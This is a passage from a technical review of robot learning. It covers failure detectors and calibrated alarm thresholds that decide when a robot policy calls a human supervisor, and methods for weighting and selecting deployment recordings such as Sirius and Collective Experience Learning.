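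*Reward-DAgger* (2026), a newer comparison, used a real robot. It trained a vision-language-action model with human interventions and tested each version in 20 attempts. ThriftyDAgger and another method, Diff-DAgger, often called for help during attempts that were going to succeed, especially in the early rounds. The paper's own method calls for help based on a separate model's estimate of progress on the task, and it rarely interrupted a successful attempt. It used the same settings for eight simulated and real tasks. The comparison is small and comes from the developers of the method that did best. But it agrees with Teegavarapu and colleagues' finding that human supervisors also tend to step in when progress stalls.

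## Detecting failures in large robot models and setting the alarm threshold

An ensemble like ThriftyDAgger's takes a lot of compute for a vision-language-action model (VLA), and the developers would have to fine-tune every copy whenever new data arrive. They can instead run one model several times on the same images, which takes less compute. VLAs choose their actions partly at random, so the outputs differ slightly between runs, and a wide spread suggests uncertainty.

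Drawing several actions to check for signs of failure slows the robot. In *SAFE*, Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025) found that drawing 10 actions instead of one on a single graphics card made π0, a VLA from Physical Intelligence, 1.5 times slower, and its variant π0-FAST 2.2 times slower. An arm that takes twice as long to plan also reacts later when a parcel slips. Researchers have therefore looked for warning signs that need only one run of the large model, or a much smaller network beside it.

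### Plans, familiar states and predicted futures

Many VLAs plan a short sequence of actions, carry out the first part and then plan again, so the new plan overlaps with the unused end of the old one. Sentinel, a monitor by Agia, Sinha and colleagues, includes a test called STAC that measures how much the two plans differ where they overlap. If the robot was about to go around a cup on the left and now plans to go around it on the right, something is probably wrong.

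The full STAC test compares 256 sampled actions at each step, which is practical only for small policies. Gu and colleagues also tried a version that compares single plans. On a real arm it did worse than guessing, perhaps because a frozen policy keeps producing the same plan and therefore looks consistent. Sentinel pairs STAC with a separate check on whether the task is progressing, which can detect a frozen policy.

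FAIL-Detect, by Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, uses detectors that learn from successful attempts, so no failures need to be collected. The detectors give a high score to anything that looks different from those attempts. One of them, random network distillation (RND), trains a network to copy the outputs of a second network whose weights are random and fixed. The copy is accurate on inputs like those in the successful attempts and poor elsewhere, so the size of the mismatch is the score. This suits a robot with one job, but a VLA given a new instruction is in unfamiliar states from the start and may still succeed.

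In *Multi-Task Interactive Robot Fleet Learning with Visual World Models*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) present Sirius-Fleet, which uses a network trained on robot videos to predict a compressed version of what the cameras will record over the next steps. At run time, the network generates several possible futures, and two simple detectors check them. The first is a classifier that learned from the moments just before past interventions. The second measures how far each predicted state lies from clusters of familiar ones.

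The distance threshold moves as the policy improves. Let $x$ be the share of the time that the robot works without a person in control. The threshold is the percentile

$$\theta = 95.2 - 17.7\,e^{-3.2x}$$

of the distances in earlier recordings. (The paper prints the formula with the human share in place of $x$, but that would reverse the effect that its text and plot describe.) At $x = 0.5$ the threshold is at about the 92nd percentile, and at $x = 0.9$ at about the 94th. The share of ordinary states that trigger a request thus falls from about 8% to 6%.

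To check the detectors' timing, Liu and colleagues had a person supervise simulated tasks throughout and compared the person's interventions with the states the detectors flagged. Agreement was 99% for placing a mug in a coffee machine but only 45% for turning off a tap. In all five tasks, combining the two detectors gave higher agreement than using either alone.

On 10 real tasks, the second- and third-round policies succeeded in 53% and 72% of attempts without help, and in 93% and 96% with help on request. Assuming help never caused an otherwise successful attempt to fail, it saved about 85% of the attempts that would have failed. A person had to supervise the whole first round because the classifier had no interventions to learn from. The tasks were also slow, and a person could easily correct mistakes by teleoperation.

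### Reading the VLA's internal features

SAFE, the detector that Gu and colleagues propose, uses numbers that the VLA computes anyway. Before it outputs an action, the model converts the images, the instruction and the arm's position into long lists of numbers called features. SAFE takes these from the last layer, merges them into one vector $e_t$ and passes it to a small two-layer network $g$. The failure score is a running total,

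$$s_t = \sum_{\tau=1}^{t} \sigma\big(g(e_\tau)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes each term into the range from 0 to 1. Suppose each of the first 50 steps adds 0.05, which gives 2.5. If the gripper then misses the object and the next 10 steps add 0.9 each, the score climbs to 11.5. A single odd moment can add at most 1.

To train the detector, the developers run the VLA many times and label each attempt as a success or a failure. They don't have to mark when a failure began. Training pushes the score towards its maximum at every step of a failed attempt and towards zero in a successful one. Training takes less than a minute, and the detector adds less than a millisecond per step. A second version replaces the running total with a small recurrent network (an LSTM), which keeps a memory of earlier steps.

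The real-world test used π0-FAST on a Franka arm with 13 tasks, such as closing a drawer or putting a lid on a pot. The team recorded 30 successes and 30 failures for each task and kept three tasks out of the training. The table gives the ROC-AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen failed attempt scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing gives 50%.

| Detector | Simulation, new tasks | Real arm, familiar tasks | Real arm, new tasks |
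|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE, running total | 78% | 87% | 64% |
| Distance to stored attempts | 70% | 80% | 60% |
| LogpZO, from FAIL-Detect | 71% | 64% | 52% |
| RND, from FAIL-Detect | 66% | 62% | 46% |
| STAC with single plans | 74% | 45% | 38% |
| Uncertainty of output tokens | 58% | 59% | 54% |

The simulation averages in the last two rows cover fewer models because these methods do not work with every VLA. Gu and colleagues themselves adapted the competing methods, training the two from FAIL-Detect on failures as well as successes.

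SAFE is clearly the best of these on tasks it has seen, but 64% on new tasks with a real arm is not much to rely on. Gu and colleagues suggest that the real tasks varied so much that their failures had little in common. In one simulated benchmark, by contrast, many failures looked alike, with the arm drifting into strange positions, and the features of failed attempts from different tasks were close together.

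In simulation, SAFE often raised the alarm before the point in the video where a reviewer judged that help was needed. With π0-FAST, it flagged 40% of the failures after the first step. The robot had barely moved by then, so the score can only have reflected the scene and the instruction, and SAFE was probably detecting difficult tasks. That may be useful for deciding which jobs to give to a person, but it doesn't show a supervisor what is going wrong. The reviewers also waited until a robot had been stuck for a few seconds before judging that it needed help, which makes SAFE's alarms look earlier than they were. In the real-arm examples, the alarm came after the policy had frozen or the object had slipped from the gripper.

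The labels contribute to this because they apply to whole attempts. If a robot grasps a carrot correctly and then drops it beside the bowl, SAFE's training treats the good grasp as part of a failure. In *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, Park, Li and colleagues (2026) use the same labels but require only that the highest score in a failed attempt exceed the highest score in a successful one by a margin, and that scores within a failed attempt be higher after their steepest rise than before it. They report alarms close to the start of the failure, and up to 11.7 percentage points more balanced accuracy (the average of the detection rates for failures and for successes) than the best earlier classifier. An alarm at the start of a failure is easier to interpret but leaves less time to respond, so the robot should stop by itself when the alarm sounds.

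### Conformal calibration with 19 attempts

Turning a score into an alarm requires a threshold. Conformal calibration sets this threshold using scores from a set of successful attempts, so that the false alarm rate stays below a chosen level $\alpha$. It does not assume that the scores' distribution has a particular shape.

Suppose a robot has completed 19 attempts without help, and the highest failure score in each, in ascending order, was:

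0.08, 0.11, 0.12, 0.15, 0.17, 0.18, 0.20, 0.21, 0.23, 0.24, 0.26, 0.28, 0.30, 0.33, 0.35, 0.39, 0.44, 0.52, 0.71

With $n$ attempts, the threshold is the score at position $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up. For $n = 19$ and $\alpha = 10\%$, the position is $20 \times 0.9 = 18$, so the threshold is the eighteenth score, 0.52. If the next successful attempt comes from the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to land in any of the 20 places when ranked with the other 19. Two of those places are above the eighteenth score, so the chance of a false alarm is 2 in 20.

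The number of successful attempts used to set the threshold limits how low the guaranteed false-alarm rate can be. With 19 attempts, the lowest rate that can be guaranteed is 5%, at a threshold of 0.71. Guaranteeing a rate of 1% requires at least 99 successful attempts.

SAFE varies the threshold during the attempt because its score is a running total, which grows even in successful attempts. In simplified form, the developer calculates the average score $\mu_t$ of successful attempts at each moment, records the most that each calibration attempt exceeds that average, and ranks these excesses as above. If the ranking gives 0.15 and the average is 0.10 after 2 seconds and 0.40 after 10, the thresholds at those times are 0.25 and 0.55. A score of 0.3 would then raise an alarm at 2 seconds but not at 10.

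### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee applies only to successful attempts. A detector that output random numbers would also satisfy it, and would catch about 10% of failures. A measured detection rate therefore has to accompany the guarantee.

A 10% false-alarm rate also doesn't mean that 90% of alarms are real. Gu and colleagues write that an alarm declares a failure with nominal confidence $1-\alpha$, which is easy to misread in this way. Suppose a policy makes 1,000 attempts a day, and the detector catches 80% of failures and raises a false alarm on 10% of successes. If the policy fails 10% of the time, there are 80 real alarms and 90 false ones. Once it fails only 1% of the time, there are 8 real alarms and 99 false ones. The detector and the guarantee are unchanged, but more than nine in ten alarms are now false, and the supervisor may start to dismiss them.

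The 10% false-alarm rate is also an average over possible calibration sets. With a given set of 19 attempts, there is about an 8% chance that the true rate is above 20%. With more attempts, the rate varies less from set to set.

Above all, the new attempts have to come from the same conditions as the old ones. Statisticians call this exchangeability: shuffling the old and new attempts together would make no difference to their statistics. Robots at work break this condition in several ways:

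- **The policy changes.** Fine-tuning can alter the features that SAFE uses, so the scores may shift even where the robot behaves as before. Each release therefore needs a new calibration.
- **The tasks change.** When Gu and colleagues calibrated on familiar tasks and tested on new ones, SAFE's false alarms stayed near the chosen rate in two of five settings and exceeded it in the other three. None of the other methods kept to the rate in every setting either.
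- **The site changes.** Another warehouse has different lighting, clutter and camera positions, and a threshold from the first site comes with no promise there.

Recalibrating the threshold on data from daily work can also set it too low. If every alarm leads to an intervention, the only attempts that finish without help are those that stayed below the old threshold. If the old threshold allowed 10% false alarms, a new one that allows 10% among these remaining attempts is at the 81st percentile of all the attempts that would have succeeded, so the true false-alarm rate is 19%. After another round it is 27%. To avoid this, the company can let the robot continue after an alarm in a random sample of attempts where a failure would have minor consequences.

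### Training the detector on altered scenes

In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) try to prepare SAFE for changed conditions. They keep its design, in which a small network scores the VLA's internal features at each step, but change the attempts it learns from. They add distracting objects to the scene, clutter the background or reword the instruction, then run the policy again. These attempts go into both the training and calibration sets.

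The real-arm data sets were small. For π0, the detector learned from 44 ordinary and 32 altered attempts, and calibration used 14 ordinary and 9 altered successes. The test attempts included new objects and tasks, different lighting and unusual starting positions.

The team reports F1, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of failures caught. It is 1 for a perfect detector. These are averages over nine values of $\alpha$ from 10% to 90%:

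| Setting | Alarm on every attempt | SAFE | SAFECAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, π0 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Simulation, OpenVLA | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Real arm, π0 | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| Real arm, π0-FAST | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.81 |

SAFECAST beats SAFE in every row. With π0 on the real arm, though, both have a lower F1 than a rule that raises an alarm on every attempt. That rule is useless in practice, but its F1 is high because most of those attempts failed. The detectors' lower scores show that they miss many failures. At $\alpha = 10\%$, SAFECAST's F1 with π0 was 0.30, so it caught only about one failure in five, unless its alarms were less accurate than random ones. F1 also doesn't measure how early an alarm comes.

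Adding more kinds of change did not reliably help. When Rajaprakash and colleagues added altered lighting, tabletop textures and sentence structures, the detector generally did worse than with distracting objects and simple rewording alone. A company should probably alter only the things that vary at its sites.

Training failure detectors in simulation could save robot time. A detector trained in simulation and calibrated on real attempts reached an F1 of 0.52, compared with 0.48 for one both trained and calibrated on real attempts. There were few real attempts, so the difference may be due more to the amount of training data than to the quality of the simulator.

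Rajaprakash and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't restore the conformal guarantee, because nobody knows whether the altered scenes match future changes. The smallest values of $\alpha$ in their detailed results also require more calibration data than they had. A 2% false-alarm rate requires at least 49 successful calibration attempts, but the real-arm sets had 23 for π0 and 31 for π0-FAST.

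### When a confidence score is worth using

All these methods assume that the score is higher when the robot is about to fail. In *Confidence-Gated Robot Autonomy*, Gaus, Charaja and Haeufle (2026) asked how good a model has to be before that is true. They tested classifiers that label what a person is doing from video, gaze or motion sensors, but did not test manipulation policies. The robot acts on the label if the classifier's uncertainty is below a threshold, and otherwise defers to a fallback.

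They trained the same network on between 5% and 70% of the training data to get versions of different quality. For each version, they measured the rank correlation between uncertainty and errors. They called a model competent for gating once this correlation was reliably above zero and stable across three training runs. Models reached this point at about 33% accuracy on a data set with 20 activities, 58% on one with seven and 70% on one with eight. Below these levels, predictions with low uncertainty were not reliably more accurate than those with high uncertainty.

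Seven ways of measuring uncertainty, including a three-model ensemble and simple calculations on the output probabilities, led to the same decision to act or defer in at least 97.8% of cases. The choice of threshold mattered far more. On the seven-activity data set, the error rate was 36.5% when acting on every prediction and 19.9% when acting only on the most confident 10%.

A simple simulation showed the same pattern. Each activity label stood for an arbitrary choice to steer left, right or straight through a narrow passage. The collision rate rose from 7% to 35% as the robot acted on more of its predictions. At a fixed level of autonomy, the uncertainty measures gave very similar results.

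The classifier's confidence was a poor way to detect new categories of activity. The researchers left some activities out of the training data and tested whether the classifier was less confident about them. The ROC-AUC was 35%, 42% and 49% on the three data sets, which is no better than chance. On the first data set, the classifier was more confident about the new activities (74% on average) than about the known ones (66%), probably because the new activities resembled something it had learned. Leaving out the rarest activities instead raised the ROC-AUC on that data set to 67%.

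The accuracy levels are not targets for a robot arm. A classifier makes one decision at a time, while a policy makes hundreds that affect each other, and Gaus and colleagues warn that their findings may not extend to errors that build up in this way. They also say the levels are specific to each data set. Exceeding the level did not always make confidence gating work. The 20-activity classifier was 46% accurate, well above its 33% level, but when the researchers removed half the frames from its input, gating did not reduce its errors.

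An unfinished policy's confidence may be least informative in the first weeks, when the robot fails most. A person should then watch every attempt, as in Sirius-Fleet's first round, until the developer has shown that the score separates failures from successes on that job. Showing this takes a fair amount of data. With 30 failures and 30 successes, a measured ROC-AUC of 65% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 51% to 79%, which barely excludes the 50% expected from guessing.

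The finding by Gaus and colleagues that the choice of measure hardly matters should not carry over to VLAs. In tests by Gu and colleagues, results on familiar real tasks ranged from 45% to 87% depending on the detector, and the uncertainty of the model's own outputs was among the weakest signals. The two findings are compatible because the seven measures that Gaus and colleagues compared all use the classifier's output probabilities, whereas SAFE also learns from examples of failure.

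### Weighing an error against a request for help

Gaus and colleagues suggest choosing the threshold by cost. Let $K$ be the share of cases in which the robot acts, $R$ its error rate in those cases, $C_e$ the cost of an error and $C_h$ the cost of a request for help. The average cost per case is

$$J = C_e R K + C_h(1-K).$$

This doesn't require scores that are true probabilities of failure, only a measured error rate at each threshold. For their seven-activity classifier, always acting costs $0.365\,C_e$. Acting on the most confident 10% costs

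$$0.199 \times 0.10\,C_e + 0.90\,C_h = 0.0199\,C_e + 0.90\,C_h.$$

The two settings cost the same when $0.3451\,C_e = 0.90\,C_h$, or $C_e \approx 2.6\,C_h$. The cautious setting is cheaper if an error costs more than about 2.6 times as much as a request for help.

A third option, which is to ask for help every time, costs $C_h$. With the cost of one request as the unit:

| Cost of an error | Always act | Act on the most confident 10% | Always ask |
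|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| 2.6 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 1.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 7.30 | 1.30 | 1.00 |

When an error costs more than about five times as much as an intervention, it is cheaper never to let this classifier act, because even its most confident predictions are wrong a fifth of the time. If a spoiled order costs $10 and an intervention $0.10, the ratio is 100, and no threshold can make a classifier with this error rate save money unless it is far more reliable on a much smaller share of its predictions. The formula also assumes that the person never makes a mistake and that every request costs the same.

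For a detector that watches an attempt in progress, the calculation needs a small change. Let $p$ be the policy's failure rate without help and $D$ the share of failures that the detector catches early enough for a supervisor to fix. The cost per attempt is then

$$p(1-D)\,C_e + \big[pD + (1-p)\alpha\big]\,C_h.$$

This example uses $p = 10\%$, the same two costs, and invented figures for the detector. A high threshold that catches 60% of failures and raises false alarms on 5% of successful attempts costs about $0.41 per attempt. A lower threshold that catches 80% of failures and raises false alarms on 20% of successful attempts costs about $0.23, even though more than two-thirds of its alarms are false. It also increases requests from 105 to 260 per 1,000 attempts. The high threshold becomes cheaper only if a request costs more than about $1.29, which can happen when requests queue for a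 busy supervisor and robots sit idle.

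## Choosing which deployment data to train on

A developer sets an alarm threshold to decide when a robot calls a person. After the shift, the developer also decides which of the day's recordings to train the next policy on and how much weight to give each. The same signal can inform both decisions. In Sirius-Fleet, for example, Liu and colleagues use supervisors' interventions to train both the policy and the detectors that call for help. This saves labelling, but a signal that works well for one decision can work badly for the other.

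### Calling a person and weighting a recording

A robot has to call for help before anyone knows how the attempt will end, but the developer can wait until afterward to decide how much weight the recording gets in training. By then, the developer knows the outcome and can compare the recording with thousands of others. The developer can also change the weight in the next training run. However, a bad choice of training data can affect every robot that receives the update.

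All four combinations occur in practice:

| | Worth training on | Little to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Needs a person | The gripper drops a new kind of pouch, and the supervisor picks it up | A loose cable blacks out a camera |
| Needs nobody | The policy fumbles a box and recovers by itself | The thousandth smooth attempt with the same box |

A company that saves only the attempts in which the robot called for help loses the recoveries that the policy made on its own. It also loses the failures that the detector missed. For example, if the robot never calls for help while crushing thin-walled boxes, the next policy gets no corrections for thin-walled boxes. Saving and reviewing a random sample of the other attempts helps to prevent this.

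Corrupted recordings have to be removed first. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) recommends checking for sensor failures, wrong timestamps and calibration drift before labelling outcomes. A recording of a robot dropping a parcel is useful for training, but one with shifted timestamps pairs each image with the wrong action.

### Novelty, interventions and failures

Developers can select recordings by how unfamiliar the states were, by where a person intervened, or by which attempts failed:

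| Selection by | Finds | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | New objects and positions, even if nothing went wrong | Familiar steps that need precision |
| Intervention | Moments when a person thought help was necessary, with actions to copy | Mistakes that nobody noticed or could stop in time |
| Failure | Mistakes that spoiled the result, noticed or not | Near misses, and the moment when the mistake began |

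Novelty takes the least effort to use of these signals because it needs no labels. But it doesn't show what the robot should have done, and catching failures in familiar states requires a second signal, such as ThriftyDAgger's task risk.

Interventions are especially useful for training because they include human actions. But a supervisor who trusts the robot intervenes less, so there are fewer recordings of the robot's mistakes.

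Selecting by failure requires only a label for each attempt, but *CalVLA* (2026) points out that this label does not show which action caused the failure or supply a better one. Some developers therefore train only on successes. *Agentic-Teacher* (2026) objects that this mostly reinforces what the policy can already do and never shows it how to recover from a failed state. In that paper's simulated experiments, an AI coding agent examines failed attempts and writes short programs that demonstrate a recovery from the state where the policy got stuck.

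Failed attempts are worth storing even if nobody wants the policy to imitate them. *Building a Scalable, Reproducible, Evaluatable, and Closed-Loop Simulation Environment Foundation* (2026) recommends labelling them by type, such as a slipped object or a misunderstood instruction, and sampling rare types more often. Developers can later use the labels to search for a particular weakness.

### When novelty is only noise

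Some recordings keep a high novelty score however often the developer trains on them. Suppose the score is the error that a network makes in predicting the next camera image. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) writes the next observation as

$$o' = g(s',a) + \epsilon,$$

where $g$ depends on the next state $s'$ and the action $a$, and $\epsilon$ is random noise unrelated to either. Even a network that has learned $g$ perfectly still has an average squared error equal to the variance of $\epsilon$. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem. In the thought experiment described in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018), an agent that receives rewards for prediction errors is drawn to a television showing static, because it can never predict the next frame.

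In a warehouse, the static might be a flickering lamp reflected in plastic wrap. These invented scores show what happens if the developer selects by prediction error:

| Recording | Error before training | Error after training | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new padded envelope | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| A familiar box under a flickering lamp | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |

The envelope ranks first at the start, but after one round of training the box ranks first and stays there. As the policy gets better at everything else, more of the training goes to the lamp.

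*Beyond Noisy-TVs* proposes selecting by the improvement instead of the error, which gives the box a score of zero. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) estimates the noise and subtracts it from the error, so the box also scores zero if its noise estimate is 0.80. Both methods are meant for agents that explore an environment on their own, so a company would have to test whether they work for sorting robot recordings.

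A score that doesn't improve may also mean that the robot lacks information. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) separates uncertainty into three parts: noise, uncertainty that more of the same data would remove, and uncertainty that only a different kind of data would remove. If the camera can't see into a slot, 10,000 more recordings from that camera won't show whether the box is aligned, but a camera on the robot's wrist might. In *A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task* (2026), a large share of the failures came from cameras with a poor view of the objects. If a group of recordings still has a high score after two rounds of training, the developer should stop giving it extra weight and have someone inspect the sensors.

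### Sirius: four classes of data

*Robot Learning on the Job* (Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2023; first released in 2022) presents Sirius, a system in which a supervisor watches every attempt and takes over when necessary, as in HG-DAgger. Sirius chooses training data based on when the supervisor intervened, and corrects for the supervisor's reaction time. While one policy runs, the next trains on the recordings collected so far.

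HG-DAgger trains only on human actions. Sirius also uses the robot's own actions, because a policy that nobody interrupts is usually doing something reasonable. It sorts every recorded step into one of four classes:

- **Demonstrations** are the human recordings from before deployment.
- **Interventions** are the actions of a supervisor who has taken over.
- **Pre-interventions** are the robot's last 15 actions before each takeover.
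- **Robot actions** are all the other steps the policy took by itself.

Pre-interventions have their own class because people react late. If a gear jams on its shaft, the robot may keep pushing for a while before the supervisor takes over, and without a separate class the next policy would learn to push a jammed gear. The study's operator took about 2 seconds to react on average, or roughly 15 of this robot's actions. At 30 actions per second, the same delay would cover 60 actions. A company should set the length of the pre-intervention segment from the takeover delays it measures, since a segment that is too short leaves some of the mistakes in the training data.

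When training the policy, Sirius gives no weight to the seconds just before a human intervenes, but Sirius-Fleet uses them to train its classifier to recognize when to call a person.

### The weighting rule

Let $P(c)$ be the share of class $c$ in the recordings and $P^*(c)$ the share it should have in training. Every step in the class gets the weight

$$w(c) = \frac{P^*(c)}{P(c)}.$$

Sirius sets the share of interventions to one half and that of pre-interventions to zero. Demonstrations keep their original share, and robot actions fill the rest. With an invented set of recordings, this gives:

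| Class | Share of recordings | Share in training | Weight per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 20% | 20% | 1 |
| Interventions | 10% | 50% | 5 |
| Pre-interventions | 5% | 0% | 0 |
| Robot actions | 65% | 30% | 0.46 |

One step of human correction counts about 11 times as much as one step of unassisted work. This weighting works only while demonstrations make up less than half of the recordings, because otherwise no weight is left for the robot's own actions.

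The one-half share for interventions comes from an older method, Intervention Weighted Regression (IWR), which puts all other data into a single class and so dilutes the demonstrations and keeps the mistakes made just before a takeover. In two simulated tasks, Liu and colleagues found that policies did best when interventions made up half of the training data. Removing the special treatment of demonstrations, interventions or pre-interventions made the policy worse. These tests used only the first round of deployment data, so the best share may differ once the policy seldom needs help.

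### What to discard when memory is full

Recordings accumulate quickly, and training on all of them takes longer each time. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, the robot had made more than 3,000 attempts at one simulated task and more than 1,600 at the other by the third round. The researchers limited the memory to 500 attempts and compared five rules for which attempts to discard: those with the fewest interventions, those with the most, the oldest, the newest, or a random selection.

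Discarding the attempts with the fewest interventions was the only rule that matched or beat keeping everything. With this rule, the policy also reached a 90% success rate in about half as many passes through the data. This is plausible because the rule keeps the most human corrections and the widest variety of difficult situations.

Using this rule unchanged would be risky in a company with several supervisors. In *Robot Learning on the Job*, a later study by Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2024), 12 people each supervised 150 attempts at a simulated nut-assembly task. Their average number of interventions per attempt ranged from 1.8 to 5.2. A shared memory would fill up with recordings from the people who intervene most, whether or not their corrections are good. A quota for each supervisor would prevent this.

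### How well Sirius works

Liu and colleagues tested Sirius on two simulated tasks and two real ones, in which an arm placed gears on shafts or packed a coffee pod into a drawer. They ran three rounds of deployment, each ending when the supervisor's corrections reached one-third the number of steps in the original demonstrations.

Working alone, the final policies reportedly beat the best earlier method's success rate by 8% in simulation and 27% on the real robot. With a supervisor, every attempt succeeded. The share of steps that needed a person fell from round to round, and fell further than with IWR. Plain behavior cloning on the same recordings did poorly because it copied the robot's mistakes.

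The real-robot result is more impressive but is based on less data. One operator supervised each task, and the team trained each method once and tested it in 32 attempts. If two policies both succeed about 80% of the time, chance alone could produce a measured gap of up to about 20 percentage points. The simulated results are more reliable because they come from three training runs and 100 attempts per test.

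In the study with 12 supervisors, policies trained on one supervisor's demonstrations and interventions succeeded in 44.8% to 72.7% of attempts, depending on the supervisor. Sirius still beat IWR and plain behavior cloning when the team pooled everyone's data. But for the same number of recordings, data from the best group of supervisors produced a better policy than a more varied mixture from all 12.

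*ARMADA* (2025) reports that its intervention rate fell by 23.3 percentage points after two rounds of fine-tuning, compared with 8.8 points for Sirius, an earlier system. But ARMADA started from a higher rate, partly because of the way it rewinds the robot after a mistake, so it had more room to improve.

### Learning from other robots' successes

Sirius needs a person to supply every correction, while Collective Experience Learning (CEL) stops using new corrections once the policy is fairly good. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested CEL on up to 96 two-armed robots from AGIBOT, a company that took part in the research.

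People first supply demonstrations and then corrections, using HG-DAgger on several robots at once. After that, the robots work without corrections, and an operator marks each attempt as a success or a failure. A failed attempt shows where the policy is weak but not what it should have done. Another robot may have done the same step correctly, and CEL searches for such cases:

1. When an attempt fails, the system takes up to three seconds of the recording, ending a third of a second before the attempt's recorded end. The gap leaves out moments when the robot had already failed.
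2. It converts each frame into numbers that describe the camera images and the robot's joint positions.
3. It looks through the stored successes for stretches with a similar sequence of frames. A matching stretch may last up to twice as long as the failed one.
4. It keeps the best match from each of the 10 most similar successes and adds one second before and after it.
5. It increases the priority of these stretches, so the policy trains on them more often.

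If a robot fails to put the lid on a phone box, for example, the search should return 10 occasions when a robot in a similar position succeeded. The failed actions are never used as examples to imitate.

Training uses chunks of about one second of action. After each search, the priority $w_i$ of chunk $i$ changes to

$$w_i^{\text{new}} = 0.88\,w_i + v_i,$$

where $v_i$ is the share of the chunk that lies inside a retrieved stretch. New chunks start at 0.5. If two searches in a row retrieve a chunk completely, its priority rises to 1.44 and then 2.27. If neither retrieves it, its priority falls to 0.44 and then 0.39. The policy then trains on the first chunk about six times as often as on the second.

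Yu and colleagues justify this with a simplified model in which a task succeeds only if every stage does. In that model, the benefit of one more successful example from a stage is proportional to the square of the stage's failure rate. An example from a stage that fails 20% of the time therefore has 16 times the benefit of one from a stage that fails 5% of the time. They assume that learning one stage does not affect the others, which is unlikely in a single large network.

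### What CEL achieved

The team tested each policy in 120 attempts, without help, on two robots that had not contributed training data:

| Task | Demonstrations only | With corrections | After CEL | Robots in CEL training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flower arranging | 35.8% | 98.3% | 99.2% | 16 |
| Folding a T-shirt | 65.0% | 85.8% | 98.3% | 16 |
| Charging a phone | 15.8% | 60.0% | 97.5% | 16 |
| Assembling a stool | 63.3% | 81.7% | 93.3% | 32 |
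| Packaging a phone | 1.7% | 79.2% | 98.3% | 96 |

The improvement in phone packaging is far too large to be due to chance in the test attempts. In flower arranging, CEL added one success in 120 attempts, which is too small a difference to show whether it helped. The results also depend heavily on the earlier human work, which raised the average success rate from 36.3% to 81.0% before CEL raised it to 97.3%.

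The final policies did better than six human teleoperators, whose average success rates ranged from 71.7% to 90.8% depending on the task. The operators differed greatly. In phone packaging, one succeeded in 5 of 20 attempts and two others succeeded in 19 each. The comparison partly reflects how hard it is to control two arms remotely.

To measure what the search contributes, the team repeated the phone-packaging experiment with 16 robots and changed one part at a time:

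| Version | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Before CEL | 79.2% |
| Full CEL | 86.7% |
| No search, all successes equally likely | 64.2% |
| Search, but no extra second before and after each match | 57.5% |
| Priorities fade faster (0.80 instead of 0.88) | 70.8% |
| Priorities fade more slowly (0.95) | 82.5% |

The search made a difference of 22.5 percentage points. Surprisingly, training on all successes equally left the policy worse than before. Yu and colleagues prove that a small training step on fresh successes should improve the policy, but real training takes many steps and reuses older recordings. The extra seconds also matter, perhaps because a policy has to learn to get into position for a difficult movement as well as perform it. The effect of the search is uncertain by about 10 points either way from variation in test attempts alone, and another training run could shift it further.

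Small fleets had mixed results. With four robots, phone charging rose from 60.0% to 90.0%, but phone packaging fell from 79.2% to 50.8%. With eight, T-shirt folding rose from 85.8% to 94.2%, but phone packaging (70.8%) and stool assembly (75.0%) were below their starting points. Phone packaging needed 16 robots to pass its starting point and reached 92.5% with 32. Each robot collected data for the same length of time, so larger fleets also produced more recordings, and these results do not separate the two effects. A small fleet might match a larger one by collecting for longer, but the experiment did not test this.

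CEL still needs human operators, who labelled outcomes, reset scenes and monitored safety in the 96-robot run. The fleet made 9,834 attempts in just under seven working hours, or about 24 per minute, and each needed a label and usually a reset. Yu and colleagues do not report how many operators this took. Robot faults were a smaller problem. The other robots kept working during each of the 30 incidents, so the fleet lost only 1.3% of its time.

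The search's design also limits what it can find. If no robot has ever completed a step, the system has no successful example to retrieve, but it still returns the 10 closest matches. Three seconds may also be too short to include the cause of a failure. If the robot places a charger badly in the first minute, so that the lid doesn't close in the third, the search will find examples of closing lids rather than placing chargers.

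### How selection goes wrong

When Yu and colleagues collected corrections on only one robot, success at stool assembly fell from 63.3% to 1.7%. They suspect the policy had adapted to one robot's surroundings and one operator's habits. A policy can also copy poor corrections, so they discard the start of each intervention, when people hesitate or jerk the controls, and skip the samples in each training batch that the policy fits worst. They warn that a poor fit doesn't prove the human was wrong, so this second filter may also remove good corrections for unusual situations.

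More direct checks estimate whether a recording helps. *RoboDrop* (2026) examines whether training on a recording would change the policy in a similar way to recordings known to be good. This requires a trusted reference set, which an expert may have to check by hand. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes CUPID, a method that estimates how each demonstration affects the policy's success rate. A company without either tool can train one policy with a supervisor's corrections and one without them, then run the same test on both. For CEL, someone should also watch the highest-priority stretches, because a robot that slams a lid shut still gets a success label.

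Rare hazards can disappear from the training data. If a hazard occurs in one of 5,000 attempts, a memory of 500 randomly chosen attempts has a 90% chance of containing no example. To catch this, developers can list the known hazards, store their recordings outside the ordinary memory, and count the examples of each before every training run. If there are too few, they can deliberately collect more. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) does this for collisions by recording demonstrations that pass above, to the left and to the right of an obstacle. A separate safety filter still prevents the collision, and the demonstrations teach the policy to finish the task after the filter has pushed it off its usual path.

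Deliberately causing failures on a real robot can damage it or endanger people. *CalVLA* recommends using existing supervised recordings and simulated failures first, though it did not test this advice. In the factory case study, people staged failures by teleoperating the robot, and the team warned that the resulting states may differ from those the policy reaches by itself.

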